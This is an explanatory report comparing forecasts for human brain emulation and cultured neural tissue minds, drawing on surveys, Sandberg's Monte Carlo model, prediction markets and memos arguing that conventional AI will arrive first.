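The broadest forecast for emulation comes from *What are memories made of?*, a survey that Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie conducted between August and October 2024. They emailed researchers who study the physical traces of memory and neuroscientists who had presented at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, and 230 people finished the survey.

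Most of the survey's questions were about how brains store memories. Participants also gave separate forecasts for worms, mice and humans, naming the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. The table gives the median answers.

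| | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look because participants had to round to the nearest year on a fixed list, which jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. A participant whose estimate was 2112, for example, would have chosen 2125.

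The survey's definition is also demanding because it requires a copy of a particular brain. The neuroscientists might have given an earlier date for a generic emulation.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median participant was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. But the median probability was only 62% that a complete structural map of a brain, plus recordings from its cells, would in theory be enough to make an emulation that behaved as if it had the original's long-term memories. That fell to 40% if the recordings came from other members of the species. Some participants may have given dates on the assumption that emulation is possible, even though "never" was an option. If so, the overall chance of a human emulation by 2125 is below 50%.

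Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the others responded. Two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve people's brains or bodies after death, and a grant from CryoDAO, an association that funds cryopreservation research, paid for the study. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. The results don't look like those of enthusiasts either, since 2125 is later than most other forecasts.

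### Sandberg's simulated futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built a forecast from its parts instead of asking people for a date. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, calculates the result and repeats this many times to see how widely the results vary. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three technologies is ready:

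T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

To find the hardware date, he drew a level of detail for the emulation, usually close to the electrophysiology level, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He then calculated when that budget would buy enough computing power. For the scanning and neuroscience dates, he assumed that large-scale research would begin within the next 30 years. Scanning would take 10 years from then, give or take 10. The time needed to learn how to turn scans into working models was much less certain, with a spread of 30 years. For example, if computers were ready in 2045, scanning in 2038 and neuroscience in 2061, emulation would arrive in 2061.

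The median date of 2064 counts only the modeled futures in which emulation arrived. In 20% of all the modeled futures, computers stopped improving before they were powerful enough. Counting those as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40% and moves the year with even odds to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. The model also assumes that brains are computable and that scans can capture what matters, so the true chance is lower still.

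The results depend heavily on how computing power grows in the long run. Sandberg tried two sets of historical data with an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, and also tried a steady exponential trend.

| Assumption about computing | 25% of arrivals by | 50% by | 75% by | Futures without enough computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, older data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
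| Steady exponential trend | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

In *Computing cost floor soon*, Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the model, which used the older data. He found it very implausible that computing costs would soon reach a permanent floor, or that funding for an emulation project would never grow. The exponential version removes the limit on computing, but its median is 51 years later because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

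The 2064 estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because the choice of curve can move it by half a century. Sandberg says the predictions need "a great deal of salt" because the inputs are his own guesses. One of those guesses now looks doubtful. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of his futures, but the people who reviewed the field in 2025 think a lack of experimental data is holding it back more than computers. His budget also covers only computing, although mapping a human brain would currently cost far more than $1 billion.

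### Prediction sites and people in the field

Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) collects estimates from users of a forecasting website. In a copy from October 2025, the combined estimate from 173 forecasters was November 2073. Both figures were the same two months earlier, so few people seem to have been updating the estimate. It is close to Sandberg's but only weakly confirms it, since forecasters may well have known his result.

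Manifold, where people bet with play money, has produced much earlier dates. In February 2026, its market *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* gave a 34% chance of an upload by 2040 and 52% by 2050, but it had only about six traders. The market resolves if a reputable institution or a peer-reviewed journal announces that somebody's mind is running on a computer. The premature claims about Eon's fly show that an announcement might come well before a real emulation.

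Another Manifold market gave emulation a 48% chance by 2039, according to a commenter on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). A second commenter replied that Manifold is weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because traders have strong incentives to bet on questions that resolve soon. A trader who bet against a bad price in this market might wait more than a decade for the payout.

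People who work on emulation expect it sooner than the surveyed neuroscientists do. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish could arrive between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he suggests that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these estimates optimistic. The mouse could take 10 years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He gives no probabilities for these dates.

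In May 2026, the Allen Institute also said human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the fish. The institute was describing the 2025 report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers co-wrote, so this isn't an independent forecast.

Schons is also more optimistic than the surveyed neuroscientists about small animals. He expects an emulation of a fly or a fish by 2034, whereas the median neuroscientist was only 50% confident of a worm emulation by 2045, even though a worm's nervous system is far smaller. The difference may be partly because worms are unusually hard to record, and the survey's strict definition may also have made respondents cautious. If neither a fly nor a fish has been convincingly emulated by the mid-2030s, a human emulation in the late 2040s will look very unlikely.

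### Few dates for cultured tissue

Forecasts for cultured tissue mostly concern useful computing. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, describes organoids as a possible basis for new kinds of computer, with applications in AI, robotics and links between brains and machines. It says the tissue is hard to grow, connect and teach, and that results are unreliable because small changes in an organoid's surroundings can significantly alter its activity.

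Organoid researchers and companies give timescales with a similar focus. FinalSpark's ten-year forecast, for example, is for useful computers, not tissue that could reason or hold a conversation. Apart from Warwick's prediction of thinking robots "in the near future", there seems to be no dated forecast of a human-level tissue mind.

If a tissue mind needs about 18 years to grow up, a laboratory would have to start growing one by about 2042 for it to arrive by 2060. Researchers would need to have solved the problems of oxygen, layout, survival and lasting memory before starting. The laboratory could start later if the tissue developed faster, but would have to start earlier to allow for failed attempts.

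Direct comparisons between the two routes are even harder to find. Benson-Tilsen's essay comes closest because it discusses both, but as ways of making people more intelligent. One method is to emulate a human brain and then improve the software. Another is to grow neurons in a vat and connect them to a living person's brain, which Benson-Tilsen considers scalable in principle. Citing DishBrain, Benson-Tilsen writes that growing cognitively useful tissue is "not completely out of the question", but that nobody knows whether it would be feasible.

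In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen considers brain emulation harder and more speculative than the other methods, because it has to create a working mind from nothing while they start with a normal human brain. Cultured neural tissue loses that advantage if it has to be a mind by itself, so the overview doesn't rank the two routes to an artificial mind. Benson-Tilsen also says that the numbers in its summary table are made up.

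### Why medians don't give the order

Suppose that forecasters did agree on a set of chances for each route. The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | By 2060 | 2061–2100 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Cultured tissue | 15% | 10% | 75% |

Cultured neural tissue is more likely than brain emulation to arrive by 2060. Neither has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, so the median for both is "later or never", and the medians can't be used to tell which is expected first.

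The chance that emulation comes first depends on the whole of both distributions. If E and T are the periods in which emulation and tissue arrive, and the two are independent, then

P(emulation first) = Σ P(E = t) × P(T later than t),

where the sum runs over each period t before 2100. Emulation could arrive by 2060 while tissue does not, with a chance of 10% × 85% = 8.5%. It could also arrive between 2061 and 2100 while tissue fails to arrive by 2100, with a chance of 30% × 75% = 22.5%. Together these make 31%.

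The same calculation for tissue gives 15% × 90% = 13.5% for the early period and 10% × 60% = 6% for the later one, or 19.5% in total. Both routes succeed in the same period in 4.5% of cases, and neither succeeds by 2100 in the remaining 45%. So emulation is more likely to come first, even though tissue is more likely to succeed in the early period.

Medians that count only successful cases would be misleading here because they leave out how likely each route is to succeed. Of the cases in which tissue arrives by 2100, 60% fall before 2061, so its median date is 2060 or earlier. Only 25% of emulation's successes come that early, so its median date is later. Judged by these medians alone, tissue would appear to be ahead. Sandberg's 2064 is a median of this kind, so comparing it with a date for tissue would be a mistake without also considering each route's chance of success.

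The assumption that the two routes are independent is also doubtful. Both use stem cells, microscopes, electrodes and software for interpreting neural activity. Emulation researchers may need cultured neurons to discover how synapses change, and tissue researchers could use detailed brain maps to decide which regions to grow and connect. A breakthrough could therefore bring both dates forward, and a long decline in neuroscience funding could delay both. But researchers on the two routes might also compete for the same money and staff, so that success in one slowed the other.

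A set of 100 equally likely futures, ranked from best to worst for brain technology, illustrates how much this could matter. If the two routes always did well together, both would arrive by 2060 in the best 10 futures. In the next 5, tissue would arrive by 2060 and emulation later in the century. In the next 10, both would arrive between 2061 and 2100. In the next 15, only emulation would arrive by 2100, and in the last 60, neither would. At the other extreme, the two routes would never both succeed by 2100. The table compares these cases, using the same invented chances throughout.

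| Link between the routes | Emulation first | Tissue first | Same period | Neither by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 19.5% | 4.5% | 45% |
| Always do well together | 15% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Never both succeed by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 35% |

Emulation leads in every row only because its invented probability of arriving by 2100 is higher. A real forecast would need defensible probabilities for both routes and an estimate of how closely they are linked. There is no defensible probability for tissue, and the invented 15% by 2060 is probably too high, given how much a laboratory would need to have solved by about 2042.

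### Why conventional AI will probably precede both

Metaculus forecasters give emulation a 1% chance of being the first successful route to "human-level digital intelligence", so they clearly expect conventional AI to get there first. The figure doesn't cover cultured tissue, which isn't digital. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that opinions differ but that researchers tend to expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come from something other than emulation. AGI usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of mental tasks.

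Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI more than 40 years before brain emulation. Their estimate for the announcement of the first general AI system was November 2030 in one copy of the site's question list from July 2026, and October 2032 in another reading from the same month. About 1,800 people had forecast a related question about "weakly general" AI, roughly ten times as many as had forecast emulation.

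The AI forecasts could be much too early, and a system might meet Metaculus's criteria without being able to keep learning over years as people do. But with a gap of four decades, AI could arrive 30 years later than forecast and still come first.

AI forecasters also have more to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures, explains how to estimate the computing effort needed to automate coding from AI companies' revenue and how much AI already speeds up work. Forecasters have no comparable measures for a mind made by emulation or from tissue. Sales of small cultures for drug testing, for example, would be of little use in predicting when tissue could do an office job.

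*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an online memo by djbinder, gives the most detailed argument that AI will come first. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, but human emulation not before the mid-2040s without AGI's help. Even those emulations might run for only a few seconds and have fixed synapses. The memo relies mainly on the 2025 report and on Schons's dates, so it isn't an independent forecast of emulation. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for the rough calculations and the writing.

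The memo's argument depends partly on funding, which it puts at the low tens of millions of dollars a year for emulation and hundreds of billions for AI. According to the memo, AI-scale spending would bring emulation forward but is unlikely before AGI exists. Even a sudden billion dollars would be hard to use well, because such a small field would need years to train people and build laboratories.

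Brain research might also advance AI before anyone emulates a brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems in emulation would be quite bad, because extracting some of the brain's abilities is much easier than copying the whole brain. For example, if researchers discovered a rule by which the cortex learns from few examples, engineers could immediately try it in an artificial network without scanning a brain. The resulting neuromorphic AI could reach human level while researchers were still trying to emulate a mouse brain.

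One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees but makes an exception for projects that map whole brains, which they consider beneficial. Maps also probably affect timing less than learning rules do, because maps give engineers less to copy. Research on cultured tissue carries the same risk of helping conventional AI. If a laboratory worked out why one culture kept its skills and another lost them, programmers might be able to use the answer.

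The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress. If that is right, conventional AI will probably come first, without much help from brain research. If neuroscience contributes more than the memo assumes, neuromorphic AI could come first instead, still ahead of emulation.

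For a biological route to win, AI progress would probably have to stall for decades or governments would have to stop it. The memo considers a worldwide moratorium on AI development, during which emulation could catch up. If emulations were useful enough to justify waiting for them, the memo's guess is that there would be about a 10% chance of international politics allowing a moratorium. On the memo's assumptions, it would have to last until at least the mid-2040s, unless researchers could use very capable AI to speed up work on emulation.

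### Which route would advanced AI speed up more?

If AI does arrive first, it could change the order of the two biological routes. The memo estimates how quickly people could make a human emulation with the help of superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment:

1. Working out the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine their molecules, and each batch would need one to three months to mature.
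2. Testing the method on at least one mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

These steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, the work would take about six months in a very optimistic case and could easily take more than a year. Faster thinking would not remove the physical work. One microscope would need an estimated 16,000 years to scan a human brain, according to the memo, so a three-month scan would take 64,000 microscopes working in parallel. This estimate assumes engineers can combine the speed of one existing kind of microscope with the resolution of another.

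The timetable for testing looks too short. A few weeks with an emulated mouse couldn't show that it would stay stable over years of learning, and a human emulation would also need a long trial. According to the memo, emulations would run at up to about five times natural speed. At that speed, testing ten years of learning would take two years.

Schons also doubts that AI would speed up emulation as much as people familiar with recent AI progress might expect. The work consists of dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry. If AI made half of the work instantaneous but left the other half unchanged, the project would take half as long, however capable the AI was. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to improve the laboratory work too, perhaps by running many robots at once.

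AI could help tissue researchers design channels for oxygen, choose chemical signals and interpret the cells' activity. It could also teach a culture around the clock, but it could not simply run living neurons faster. If AGI arrived in October 2032 and a laboratory immediately began growing a tissue mind at a human pace, the mind would finish its basic education in about 2050. An emulation that took 20 months to make and 2 years to test would be ready in 2036, and it would arrive before the tissue mind even if it took ten years longer.

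The experiment with older stem cells by Arlotta's team suggests, though, that the 18 years might be shortened. An AI that found a way to speed up human neurons without damaging the circuits they form could remove much of tissue's disadvantage, but nobody knows whether that is possible. On present evidence, AI would probably help emulation more, because more of the work is digital and researchers can do much of the rest in parallel.

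Metaculus's forecasts seem to imply a much smaller effect. They put general AI in the early 2030s and emulation in 2073, a gap of about 40 years, but according to the memo, AI could deliver emulation in a few years at most. The forecasters may share Schons's doubts, or they may not have considered the two questions together. They may also expect few people to want emulations once AI is available.

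The memo estimates that an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional and much less for AI. Metaculus forecasters give a lower median of $7,620 for an hour of the first emulation's experience, but their range runs from $138 to $381,000. At most of these prices, an emulation would be too expensive for ordinary office work. A tissue mind would face the same competition from professionals and AI, and it would first need a much longer education.

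Once conventional AI can do most mental work, some people might still pay for an emulation because they want a copy of themselves or of somebody they love. Cultured tissue couldn't offer that, and its medical uses don't require it to become a mind, so emulation may keep a source of funding that tissue minds lack.
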